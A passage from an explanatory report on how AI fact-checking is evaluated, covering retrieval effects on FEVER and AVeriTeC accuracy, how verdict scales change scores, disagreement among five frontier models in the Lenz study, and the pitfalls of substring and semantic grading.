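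One claim in FEVER was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to their country. The system found a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The model correctly reasoned that the claim was refuted, but then gave "supported" as its verdict. The checking program found no passage that backed this verdict and replaced it with "not enough information", which was also wrong. Better searching could not have prevented this error, and grading only the final label would not have shown that the model's reasoning was correct.

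The checking program caused a good share of the errors on real-world claims, where it lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%. One of its rules required extra proof for claims about what somebody had said, and it identified those claims by their verbs. It included "35% of revenue goes to states" because it mistook "states" for a verb. In other cases the model was stricter than the annotators. For example, it did not count evidence that a story came from a satirical website as enough to show the story was false, though many human fact-checkers would.

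The team then ran the same claims against much larger collections: all of Wikipedia for the FEVER claims, and archived web pages for the AVeriTeC ones. Accuracy fell sharply:

| | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the annotators' evidence | 81% | 74% | 65% |
| Full collection | 62% | 57% | 36% |

For comparison, answering "refuted" every time would score 66% on the AVeriTeC claims.

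Evidence that the search missed may explain the fall in accuracy on AVeriTeC, where only six claims reached the model with text from every page that the annotators had cited. It does not explain the fall on the Wikipedia claims, because the system got 101 of the 128 supported or refuted claims right in both conditions. Nearly all the loss came from the 65 claims whose correct verdict is "not enough information", where the number of correct replies fell from 49 to 14. With all of Wikipedia to search, the system found pages on the right subject, and the model then gave a firm verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether evidence that the annotators had overlooked justified some of these verdicts.

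Other studies also found that models are poor at recognising when they lack evidence. When the matching summary was missing from the prompt, the models tested by DeVerna and colleagues often chose another label instead of "not enough information". Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, gave GPT-4 Google results for claims taken from invented news stories. With these results, the model left fewer claims undecided but made more wrong judgements, partly because the results were irrelevant or poor. It often gave a verdict even when the search had returned nothing.

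Pavlíček and colleagues found that letting the model ask follow-up questions or plan its own searches did not consistently help either, though it multiplied the number of model calls. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, an agent that chose its own searches used about nine calls per claim and scored 1.5 percentage points lower than a single search, with a 95% interval from 5.2 points lower to 2.1 higher. Small differences in such tests mean little, because the model changed its verdict on 20 of 293 claims when the team sent it identical prompts a second time.

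These results come mainly from one small model, and a stronger one might use extra searches better. When the team gave identical evidence to ten open models with 9 billion to 122 billion parameters, the larger ones showed no clear advantage, and no model came first on all three datasets. But the ten did not include any leading commercial models, the newest of which were the best at judging supplied evidence on SciClaimEval.

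### Two verdicts or five

The verdict scale can change a score even when the evidence stays the same. Suppose PolitiFact rates a claim "true" and a model rates it "mostly true". The model's answer counts as an error on PolitiFact's own scale, but as correct if the researchers merge "true" and "mostly true" into one label.

Here are five invented claims, graded on four scales:

| PolitiFact's verdict | Model's verdict | Five labels | Three labels | Two labels, "half true" counts as true | Two labels, "half true" counts as false |
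|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Mostly true | wrong | right | right | right |
| False | False | right | right | right | right |
| Half true | Mostly true | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| Half true | True | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| Mostly false | Half true | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| **Accuracy** | | **20%** | **40%** | **80%** | **60%** |

The same five verdicts can score anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on how many categories the scale has and where the researchers divide them. With fewer categories, near misses can count as correct.

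Sahitaj and colleagues measured the effect on their PolitiFact claims. They merged "pants on fire" into "false" to get five labels, then merged the two labels at each end to get three, and finally counted "half true" as true to get two. They ran the model afresh on each scale instead of merging its old replies. With web snippets, Llama 3.3 70B did as follows:

| Scale | Random guessing | Llama 3.3 70B | Share of the possible improvement over guessing |
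|---|---|---|---|
| Five labels | 21.3% | 40.5% | 24% |
| Three labels | 37.1% | 58.9% | 35% |
| Two labels | 50.1% | 73.4% | 47% |

Part of the rise is due to chance, because a guess is more likely to be right when there are fewer labels. The last column corrects for this with the formula for chance-corrected agreement, and the share still nearly doubles from five labels to two. So the model was better at deciding which side of the line a claim fell on than how far from the line it was.

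Cutting the number of labels from five to two raised the model's accuracy by 33 percentage points, while adding web snippets raised it by five points on the five-label scale and three on the two-label scale. A new system could therefore seem far better than an older one just because its developers tested it with fewer labels.

Studies with the same number of labels may still treat "half true" differently. Sahitaj and colleagues count it as true, while *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) counts it as false. *ToE* (2026) uses three labels for PolitiFact claims, including "uncertain", a verdict that PolitiFact does not have. The treatment of half-true claims matters because they make up a fifth of Sahitaj and colleagues' set. Under their rule, 53% of the claims are true, so always answering "true" would score 53%. If half-true claims counted as false, always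 answering "false" would score 67%, only six points below Llama's score under the original rule.

A long scale can also include distinctions that have little to do with truth. PolitiFact uses "pants on fire" for claims that are both false and ridiculous. In the study by DeVerna and colleagues, the best system (GPT-4o Search with summaries) correctly labeled at least 93% of the claims in each of the other five categories, but only 64% of those rated "pants on fire". It probably labeled many of the rest "false", which would matter little to a user who wants to know whether to believe a claim.

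However, political claims are often partly accurate but misleading, and a model that can only say "true" or "false" cannot tell the user so. The two-label score is a reasonable guide to whether a model will reject an outright falsehood, but it shows little about whether the model can explain what is wrong with a half-truth.

### Languages and kinds of claim

Even with a fixed scale and no evidence, accuracy varies with the claims. Saju and colleagues asked five older models to label 61,514 claims in 30 languages "true", "false" or "no verdict" from memory. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73%, but it declined to classify 43% of the claims, so the 73% must refer only to the rest. If refusals counted as errors, its accuracy would be about 42%, well below GPT-3.5's 58%.

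GPT-3.5 was wrong on 50% of the claims in Serbian, 46% in Arabic and 42% in Polish, compared with 17% in German and 12.5% in Dutch. Some of this difference could reflect which claims fact-checkers in each country choose. If they publish almost only debunks, a model that leans towards "false" will score well in their language. But even after the researchers accounted for the verdict, the topic and other features, the odds of a correct answer in Arabic were less than half those in English. These are old models, though the Stanford news test of February 2026 also found lower accuracy in Hindi than in the other languages it covered.

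All five models did worse on claims worded as facts than on claims worded as opinions, by 10 to 19 percentage points. GPT-4o scored 65% on claims worded as facts and 79% on those worded as opinions. Saju and colleagues suspect that the models rely on tone and plausibility, which would make a false claim in sober language hard to catch. They also found that GPT-4o did better on claims from after its training data ended (80%) than on earlier ones (73%), which is odd if it was relying on remembered facts. This result fits their suspicion, but it could also mean that the later claims were easier or that OpenAI had updated the model with newer information.

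Accuracy also depends on the subject of the claim. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 37% of claims about the economy and the environment but only 22% of those about health. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM-4 made more errors on local news than on national or international news, and more on events than on lasting facts such as which states border each other. They think the training data contained more about the easier topics. If so, a chatbot working from memory is least reliable on local and recent claims, which professional fact-checkers are also least likely to have covered.

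## How far do models disagree with one another?

When no fact-checker has covered a claim, researchers may have no answer key to grade a chatbot against, but they can still compare the verdicts of several models. In a study from August 2026, five leading models with web search gave the same verdict on only 37% of claims. Most disagreements were between neighbouring verdicts, such as "true" and "mostly true". On 3% of claims, one model rated the claim "true" while another rated it "false".

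### Five models and 997 claims

The study comes from Lenz, a Bulgarian company that sells automated fact-checking. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026) uses 1,000 claims that Lenz's users submitted in May 2026 or later. The claims ranged from votes in the US Senate to the production history of a cartoon series. Lenz's software rewrote each claim in neutral, checkable wording, so every model received the same text.

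The models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Sonar Deep Research, from the search company Perplexity. Each wrote a few sentences of reasoning, chose one of five verdicts from "true" to "false", and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. The prompt defined every verdict in a few words. For example, "mostly true" meant "largely accurate with minor caveats or omissions".

Claude Fable 5 returned no valid output for 145 of the claims. The researchers reran these on another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, and dropped the three that still had no usable verdict. About one in seven of the verdicts listed under Claude Fable 5 therefore came from Opus 4.8.

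On the remaining 997 claims, all five models agreed 365 times. One model dissented on 246 claims and two on 274, and on 112 no verdict had a majority. The next table shows how far apart the two most distant verdicts were:

| Largest gap | Example | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | all five say "true" | 365 | 37% |
| One step | "true" and "mostly true" | 400 | 40% |
| Two steps | "true" and "mixed" | 123 | 12% |
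| Three steps | "true" and "mostly false" | 75 | 8% |
| Four steps | "true" and "false" | 34 | 3% |

The models were not unanimous on 63% of claims, which is the study's headline figure. The 23% of claims on which models were at least two steps apart matter much more to a user. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated so that smaller gaps count as less disagreement, was 0.77. That is slightly below the 0.80 that Krippendorff recommends for data that researchers mean to rely on.

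The 63% also depends on the size of the panel, because ten models would be unanimous less often than five. Pairs of models gave the same verdict on between 49% and 76% of claims, with an average of about 64%, so someone who asks one chatbot and then another would get different verdicts on a little over a third of claims.

Some of that difference is due to chance. Each model judged each claim once, and a model can change its verdict when asked again, as Full Fact saw in its daily tests. Pavlíček and colleagues repeated their prompts to a small model. If verdicts changed at the rate they found, five runs of a single model would not all agree on roughly 15% of claims.

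Disagreement was most common on health claims, where 30% had a gap of at least two steps, and least common on history, where 13% did. The samples for most other subjects are too small to rank them.

Lenz has a commercial reason to emphasise disagreement. Its product combines models from several vendors, and Lenz cites the 63% on its company page to explain why it built the product. The company has published the individual verdicts and its code, so outsiders can check the counts, and there is more reason to be suspicious of its choice of headline than of its data.

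### Models that avoid the middle

The models differed greatly in how often they used the three middle verdicts:

| Model | True | Mostly true | Mixed | Mostly false | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 7% | 4% | 5% | 23% |
| Grok 4.5 | 59% | 14% | 3% | 7% | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51% | 20% | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 41% | 26% | 5% | 14% | 14% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 32% | 28% | 12% | 16% | 11% |

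Suppose a politician says that a programme created 50,000 jobs, and the official figure is 49,200. Two models could both find the official figure, but one could call the claim "true" and the other "mostly true". Their verdicts would count towards the 63% even though the models agreed on every fact.

The table shows how much disagreement such habits can cause. Gemini said "true" for 60% of claims and Sonar for 32%, so they can't both have said "true" on more than 32%. Adding up the smaller share for each verdict gives 32 + 7 + 4 + 5 + 11 = 59%. That is the highest agreement their habits allow, and their actual agreement was 49%, the lowest of any pair. If "mostly true" counted as true and "mostly false" as false, the same sum would allow agreement on about 91% of claims. So Gemini and Sonar came down on the true side about equally often, and differed mainly in how often they qualified the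 verdict. (The shares can't show whether they chose the same side on the same claims.)

Gemini and Grok, which used the middle of the scale least, agreed most often, on 76% of claims. But they also contradicted each other directly. The study lists twenty of the 34 claims that at least one model rated "true" and another "false", and Gemini and Grok gave those opposite verdicts on sixteen of the twenty. The list favours claims without a majority verdict, so this rate is not typical. It does show that two models can often give identical verdicts and still have some of the widest disagreements.

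Several of the twenty claims are very obscure, such as one that no lossless copy of a certain album exists and another about why a Turkish YouTuber delayed a video. For these, "not enough evidence" may well be the right answer, but the models were not allowed to give it, so some of the recorded disagreements may be between two forced guesses. Jordanov and colleagues argue that models differ in how readily they abstain and that an abstention gives the user no result. Yet Lenz's own product answers "No Public Record" when it can't settle a claim.

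In May 2026, an earlier version of the study (Jordanov, 2026) also found that models often disagreed, with five models not unanimous on 67% of another 1,000 claims. That version used four verdicts without defining them, and some of the models had no web search. A model without search could only guess whether Ukraine had carried out a drone attack on Moscow on 18 May 2026, as one claim stated. Posting as kostaj in the Hacker News thread *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks* (2026), Jordanov said that 21% of the claims had received both a "true" and a "false" verdict.

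Between the two versions, the headline rate fell only slightly, from 67% to 63%, while direct clashes fell from 21% to 3%. Web search probably removed many of the clashes, but the claims, models and verdict scale also changed, so the drop does not measure the effect of search alone.

### Does confidence help?

For a user who sees only one model's answer, its stated confidence gives very little warning that a claim is disputed, because the models rated their confidence 9 or 10 on 76% of their answers. Gemini did so on 96% of claims and Claude on 50%, so a 9 from Gemini is much less informative than a 9 from Claude. Krippendorff's alpha for the confidence ratings was only 0.44.

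Gemini never gave a rating between 2 and 7, but it gave the lowest rating, 1, on 24 claims. The published totals imply that at most three of those 24 had verdicts two or more steps apart, a lower rate than for the whole set. Perhaps Gemini sometimes used 1 to mean complete certainty, as on a scale from 0 to 1.

The lowest confidence rating from any of the five models is a better guide to disagreement. Verdicts were two or more steps apart on 54% of claims where at least one model gave a rating of 6 or less, but on only 3% of claims where all five gave a 9 or 10. This partly reflects the verdicts themselves, since models gave a 9 or 10 to 92% of their "true" verdicts but only 49% of their "mostly true" ones. The lowest rating also has limited practical use, because anyone who has all five ratings also has the five verdicts and can compare them directly.

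### Grok and Perplexity on X

People who check claims on X tag a chatbot under a post and ask whether it is true, rather than choosing from a list of five verdicts. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 English-language requests of this kind to Grok and Perplexity from February to September 2025. The two bots' ratings agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false.

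By coincidence, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar also agreed on 53% of claims in the Lenz study, but they directly contradicted each other on at most 3%. Newer models may explain part of this lower rate of contradiction. The Lenz claims were also easier to compare because each was a single, neutrally worded statement, while a post on X can contain several claims and two bots may respond to different ones.

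Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and that the reverse was true for Perplexity. When the two bots disagree about a post, Republicans and Democrats may therefore tend to get different answers.

The study also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's ratings agreed with the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through its API did better than the public bot, and their agreement with the fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another.

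The September 2026 revision of *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) uses 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The gap is much smaller than in the first version, but more than half of the change comes from lower agreement among the fact-checkers. The result is therefore only weak evidence that Grok is more accurate than the first version suggested. It more strongly suggests that posts on X are hard to rate, since no model could match all three professionals when they agree with each other on only about 60% of ratings.

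For their own comparison, Wack and Warren had Sonar judge the posts behind 600 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Among the posts it could resolve, Sonar agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. These rates are far above 52.6%, mainly because they cover only posts that both models judged true or false. Where Grok had given a mixed answer, Sonar judged 100 of 167 claims accurate and the rest inaccurate.

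Some disagreement between bots may also arise when researchers turn free text into verdicts. In Wack and Warren's study, two people sorted 100 of Grok's replies into "true", "false", "mixed" and "declined", and chose the same category for 84. When both read a reply as a firm "true" or "false", they almost always agreed on which it was. They disagreed mainly about whether a heavily qualified reply counted as a firm verdict.

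### What disagreement implies about accuracy

The Lenz study has no answer key, so it can't show how often any model was right. Its results do limit how often two models could both be right, because when they give different verdicts on a claim, at most one can match a key with a single verdict per claim.

One of the claims was "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world." Claude and Grok rated it "mostly true", Gemini rated it "true", and GPT and Sonar rated it "false". The disagreement may come from the word "illegal", since a country can refuse to recognise slavery without making it a crime. At least three of the five verdicts are wrong whatever the correct answer is, and all five are wrong if it is "mixed".

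The same reasoning gives a ceiling for the whole set. At most five verdicts can be right on each unanimous claim, four where one model dissented, three where two dissented, and two where there was no majority:

365 × 5 + 246 × 4 + 274 × 3 + 112 × 2 = 3,855

The models gave 4,985 verdicts in total, and their average accuracy can't be above 77%. Gemini and Sonar agreed on 49% of claims. At most one of them could be right about each of the remaining claims, so the average accuracy of these two models can't exceed 74.5%.

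These ceilings apply to the models' average accuracy, so a single model can exceed them. Claude could have been right on all 997 claims, and Sonar would then have been right on only the 57% where the two agreed. Accuracy also has no lower limit, because all five models could be wrong where they agree.

Agreeing with the other models doesn't make a model more accurate. When at least three of the other four models agreed on a verdict, Claude matched it 86% of the time and Sonar 63%. But Sonar could still be the most accurate of the five if many of the claims needed a qualified verdict, because it often gave one.

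The 77% ceiling also depends on treating every near miss as an error. If a grader accepted any verdict within one step of the answer key, all five models could be right even when one model's verdict was "true" and another's was "mixed", because the key might be "mostly true". The verdicts were close enough for this on 888 of the 997 claims (89%). The disagreement data alone therefore can't show whether the models are quite accurate or quite poor. Jordanov and colleagues hope to have people label the claims, which would supply the missing key.

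## How does substring matching grade a reply, and when is it wrong?

When a test has an answer key, the easiest way to grade a reply is to have a program search it for the key's text. This can be almost perfectly accurate for short answers to factual questions. But it can get most grades wrong when replies give a verdict in free text, because they often contain words like "true" and "false" that aren't the verdict.

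### Searching for the key

A typical program works in three steps:

1. Convert the reply and every accepted answer to lower case, strip the punctuation and collapse repeated spaces. Many programs also delete "a", "an" and "the".
2. Search the reply for each accepted answer.
3. Mark the reply correct if the search finds any of them.

Exact match uses the same first step but then requires the whole reply to equal an accepted answer. With "false" as the only accepted answer, the two methods grade the Great Wall replies as follows:

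| Reply | Truly correct? | Exact match | Substring matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| "False." | yes | accepts | accepts |
| "No, that isn't true." | yes | rejects | rejects |
| "Some call this false, but the wall can be seen from the Moon." | no | rejects | accepts |
| "This is a myth." | yes | rejects | rejects |
| **Score** | **75%** | **25%** | **50%** |

Substring matching rejects two correct replies and accepts the only wrong one, so three of its four grades are wrong. Exact match makes only two mistakes, but its score is less accurate because both are wrong rejections, whereas substring matching's wrong acceptance offsets one of its wrong rejections. A grader can therefore produce a roughly accurate score while grading individual replies badly.

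Adding "isn't true" and "myth" to the accepted answers lets replies 2 and 4 pass, but reply 3 still passes too, so the score rises to 100%.

Substring matching fixes some of the problems with exact match. *PoTRE* (2026), a paper on reasoning methods, lists correct answers that exact match rejected, such as "Option I" where the key was "I", and 7/5 where the key was 1.4. Substring matching would accept the first but not the second.

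Some programs also accept a reply that is only part of the key, so "Tulsa" passes when the key is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". This is risky for verdicts, because "false" would also pass when the key is "mostly false". *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) tested three versions of a small Llama model on 35,821 factual questions. When such partial replies were no longer accepted, the models' accuracy fell by between 0.3 and 1.5 percentage points, and the gap between two of the versions grew from 5.4 points to 6.3.

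Other programs limit the length of the reply, so that a model can't pass by copying a whole passage that contains the answer. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), the limit is five times the length of the key or 15 tokens (roughly words) more than the key, whichever is larger. For the key "false", that allows about 16 words, so Reply 3, which has 13, would still pass.

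### Where the errors come from

Substring matching reverses the grade when a reply negates the answer word. "That is not true" contains "true", so the grader accepts it when the key is "true" and rejects it when the key is "false". If a model gave this reply to every test claim in *CommunityFact*, where about 63% of the claims are true, its real accuracy would be about 37%, but its score under substring matching would be about 63%.

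A reply can also pass when it mentions the key only to reject it. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) gives the example "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", which passes when the key is Edward Hopper. Tran's experiments on whether models correct their mistakes show how much this can matter. Mistral-7B, a small open model, had answered 139 trivia questions wrongly and stayed wrong when asked again. Tran then gave it the correct answer to each question, either as a plain statement or as a note from a search.

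Substring matching counted 72% of the replies to the plain statement as correct, and 71% of the replies to the note. A language model that read the replies in full counted 55% and 25% as correct. Mistral tended to repeat the answer in a longer sentence, sometimes to reject it. Substring matching therefore made the two messages look about equally effective, though the plain statement seems to have worked more than twice as often.

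Short keys also appear inside longer words, as "true" does in "untrue" and "correct" does in "incorrect". Matching only whole words fixes these cases but not "mostly true" or "half true", which are separate verdicts on PolitiFact's scale. A model that rated everything "half true" would be marked correct on every claim that PolitiFact rated "true".

Searching for whole words also causes errors in some languages. Turkish attaches endings to nouns, so "in Ankara" is "Ankara'da", and a program that strips the apostrophe and searches for "Ankara" as a whole word will miss it. *Evaluating Open-Weight LLMs for Turkish Domain Documents Under Retrieval and Hardware Constraints* (2026) lists such endings, along with number and date formats, as reasons to avoid exact matching. The researchers instead gave each question a rule suited to its answer type. For example, years had to match exactly, while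 percentages could differ slightly. Before grading any model, they also ran the rules on the expected answers, a quick check that catches rules that reject correct answers but not rules that accept wrong ones.

Substring matching also marks correct replies wrong when the list of accepted answers lacks a synonym. If the key is "Federal Bureau of Investigation", a reply of "the FBI" or "F.B.I." fails unless the list includes the abbreviation, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out. Other names for an organisation are easy to add, but a reply can reject a claim in almost unlimited ways, such as "this is a myth", "no evidence supports this" and "the photo is from 2019".

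Long replies are more likely to contain the answer key by accident. "Some sources give 1912 and others 1913" passes with either year as the key. "The figure is true, but the conclusion is false" passes whether the key is "true" or "false".

### Extracting a verdict first

A more careful program extracts a verdict from the text, usually with a list of patterns, and compares it with the key. The order of the patterns matters. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) used such rules to build an answer key by sorting fact-checkers' verdicts into "true", "false" and "other". Any verdict containing the word "false" or "scam" became "false". The program filtered out "not correct" before it searched for "correct", which it took to mean "true". In the opposite order, it would have labelled "not correct" as "true".

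Good ordering doesn't prevent every error. A rule that treats "false" anywhere in the text as a verdict of false will also count "partly false" and "not false" as false. Fact-checkers try to word their verdicts clearly, which helps, but 32% of the 20,871 verdicts still did not fit "true" or "false". Chatbots' replies are less tidy. The same rule would extract "false" from reply 3 of the Great Wall example and accept the reply.

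Extraction works better when the reply marks its final answer. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), the extraction program first looked for an answer in a box, a common convention in mathematics, and then tried looser patterns. In a hand check of 500 replies, it had extracted an answer from 98.7%, with a false positive rate of 0.9%.

The rules in *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a test built from exam questions, did less well. Where the correct answer was a whole number, they found a final answer in only 74.1% of 95,072 replies. When they found one, their grade agreed with a judge model's 99.3% of the time. The main difficulty was therefore finding the answer in the reply rather than comparing it with the key. A natural compromise is to try rules first and send only the failures to a judge model, as *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) does.

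### Where substring matching works

Substring matching takes almost no computation and gives the same reply the same grade every time. Anyone with the saved replies can rerun it and see why a reply passed. It can also be very accurate. Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) used it to study factual recall in *Injecting Falsehoods*. They checked 200 randomly chosen question-answer pairs by hand and found no grading errors.

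The researchers told the models to answer in one to three words. The models named a single person, place or thing, without negations or alternative names, and their wrong answers were usually quite different from the key. A model asked where in England Judi Dench was born might correctly answer "York" or wrongly answer "Birmingham". Substring matching would also accept "New York", but a model is unlikely to give that answer. An audit that finds no errors in 200 pairs suggests that the error rate for such short answers is below about 1.5%. It doesn't show that the rate is as low for a paragraph about a disputed claim.

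Answers are less uniform in *MEMLENS* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test with 789 questions about long conversations with pictures. The correct answer may be a letter, a count, a sum of money, a date, a ranking or a refusal. Ren, Wang and colleagues report that models often wrap the answer in several sentences of explanation, and that substring matching inflates scores when the reasoning happens to mention the correct answer. They chose a judge model as their main grader instead.

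Some *MEMLENS* questions have the key "A", which is a particularly bad string to search for because nearly every English reply contains that letter. If the program deletes articles first, the key becomes an empty string, which a simple search will find in any reply.

Many of the errors come from applying one rule to every type of answer. Ren and colleagues wrote separate rules for seven types of question. One rule, for example, converts dates to a single format before comparing them. These rules agreed with the judge model on 93.6% of 12,234 replies.

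### Asking for a fixed format

A fact-checking test can avoid most of these errors by requiring a fixed label on the last line of each reply. The program then reads only that line, so the reasoning above it can mention any verdict without affecting the grade. If each Great Wall reply had ended with a label that matched its meaning, exact match on those labels would have given the true score of 75%.

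Most models follow such instructions, but some do so much more reliably than others. Bashlovkina and colleagues asked three Google models for one word, "Yes" or "No". They could not read 2% of the replies from the smallest model and 0.03% of those from the largest. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026), at most 0.2% of a Qwen model's checks contained an invalid reply, compared with between 2% and 15% of a Llama model's. Each check covered several replies, so the rate per reply was lower. The Llama model failed more often with written labels than with codes on scientific claims, but the reverse was true on FEVEROUS, another set of claims.

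Software can also enforce a format by blocking, at each step, any next piece of text that would break it. This ensures that a program can read the label, but the label may still be wrong. Ispas, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, compared this method with pattern rules for reading labels from small judge models. Enforcement helped Llama 3 8B, but the other models did better with pattern rules.

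The way a program obtains the verdict can change the score even when every reply is readable. Bashlovkina and colleagues also ignored the text and compared the probabilities that the model assigned to "Yes" and "No", which raised the same model's balanced accuracy from 0.72 to 0.77. The answer line that Walters and colleagues required also changed Luna's verdicts, so making the grading more accurate can make the test less realistic.

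### Counting refusals and unreadable replies

Some replies contain no verdict, and the score can change a great deal depending on whether they are counted as wrong or left out. If a model gives a verdict on 57 of 100 claims and gets 45 right, its accuracy is 79% with the unanswered claims left out and 45% with them counted as wrong. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) calls the first figure "selective accuracy" and the second "raw accuracy".

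Substring matching can produce an even higher figure. The reply "I can't say whether this is true or false" contains both labels, so the program marks it correct whichever label is in the answer key. If the model gave this reply to the other 43 claims, and the program graded the rest correctly, the reported accuracy would be 88%.

Researchers follow different rules for such replies. *JMed48k* (2026), a test based on Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals, unreadable replies and missing replies as wrong, so that a model can't raise its score by skipping hard questions. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* describes a program that repairs broken output where possible, grades any answer it recovers, and counts an empty answer as wrong.

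*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* instead excludes unreadable replies from the accuracy calculation because it attributes them to problems with the model rather than the extraction program. That seems a better reason to count them as errors, since a model that contradicts itself or repeats one character until it runs out of space has failed to answer the question.

Counting missing verdicts as errors can reverse a ranking. In Saju and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's accuracy drops from 73% to about 42% under this rule. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that gave no verdict on only 10% of the claims, drops from 64% to about 57% and overtakes GPT-4o.

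Neither rule suits every use. A newsroom that sends unanswered claims to a human checker may care most about accuracy on the rest, while someone who relies on a chatbot alone also needs to know how often it will answer. Declining can be the right answer, as it is for the 90 *MEMLENS* questions from which Ren and colleagues removed the evidence, and for claims on a fact-checking test whose correct label is "not enough evidence".

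Reporting accuracy together with the share of claims the model answered solves much of the problem. Ren and colleagues report both for their answerable questions. *Global-Liar* (2024), an earlier fact-checking test, similarly reports a "certainty rate", the share of statements on which a model gave a clear "true" or "false" verdict in most of five runs.

But two models may still have answered different claims. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of judge models, addresses this by repeating each comparison on only the items every model answered. This is fairer, but the remaining items may be the easier ones, on which the models differ least.

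## How does semantic grading compare meanings, and when is it wrong?

Semantic grading accepts a reply that is close enough in meaning to the answer key, so it can recognise "This is a myth" as a way of saying "false". But it can also accept a reply that contradicts the key. Many semantic graders treat "The claim is true" and "The claim is not true" as a close match because they have the same subject and nearly all the same words. How often this matters depends on the technique. In a 2025 comparison with human graders, one popular technique did only slightly better than chance, while another did about as well as a second human grader.

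Papers use the word "semantic" loosely. In practice, a semantic grader applies a fixed calculation or a trained classifier, while a judge model follows written instructions about what counts as correct. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (Makaiová, Fajčík and Jarolím, 2025) measures the "similarity" of two claims by having a chat model rate it from 0 to 4, which makes the chat model a judge. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists a small trained classifier among the judges, although it is a semantic grader.

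### Comparing whole texts

The simplest technique uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers called a vector. Its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. To grade a reply, a program takes three steps:

1. It computes a vector u for the key and a vector v for the reply.
2. It computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors.
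3. It accepts the reply if the similarity reaches a chosen threshold.

The formula is:

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the vectors. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, out of a maximum of 1.

Unrelated texts rarely have a similarity score of 0, so a score of 0.5 does not mean "half right". In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026), unrelated explanations scored between 0.30 and 0.40. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) found that the E5 family of embedding models gave scores between 0.6 and 1 even to sentence pairs that people had rated as dissimilar.

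### Comparing texts piece by piece

BERTScore works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. A language model gives each token its own vector, which also reflects the words around it. The program then finds the best match for every token in the other text:

- Recall is the average, over the key's tokens, of the highest cosine similarity to any token in the reply.
- Precision is the average, over the reply's tokens, of the highest cosine similarity to any token in the key.
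- The final score is F1, calculated from precision and recall in the usual way.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore for evaluating machine translation and image captions. In their example, older measures based on shared words rate "people like visiting places abroad" as closer to "people like foreign cars" than "consumers prefer imported cars" is. BERTScore is meant to avoid such mistakes.

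BERTScore is less suited to detecting a single word that changes a sentence's meaning. Suppose the key is "The claim is not true" and the reply is "The claim is true". For illustration, assume that identical words have a similarity of 0.95 and that the best match for "not" has a similarity of 0.60. Precision is then 0.95, recall is (4 × 0.95 + 0.60) / 5 = 0.88, and F1 is 0.91. The reply scores highly despite having the opposite meaning, because "not" is only one of the key's five tokens. BERTScore's option to give rare words more weight would probably make this problem worse, since "not" is a common word.

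### Testing whether one text follows from another

An entailment classifier takes a pair of texts and labels the first as entailing the second (if the first is true, the second must be too), contradicting it, or neutral towards it. The simplest grading rule is to accept a reply if it entails the answer key.

A stricter rule also requires the key to entail the reply. Researchers use this two-way test to group answers with the same meaning, but it grades verdicts poorly because it rejects correct replies that add detail. If the key is "false", it rejects "False, because the Moon is too far away", since "false" doesn't entail anything about distance.

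Other classifiers score how well one text agrees with another. AlignScore, for example, is a fairly small language model trained on entailment, paraphrase, fact-verification and other data. Santilli and colleagues accept a reply if its AlignScore is at least 0.5.

Entailment can be much stricter than cosine similarity. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026), four models' replies had an average cosine similarity of more than 99% to the reference summaries, but an entailment classifier found entailment in only 3.4% to 9.0% of replies and labelled 86% to 90% neutral. Neither result is a good estimate of accuracy, because nearly every reply would pass a cosine threshold, while a correct reply that leaves out one detail of a long reference would fail the entailment test.

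### Why opposites look alike

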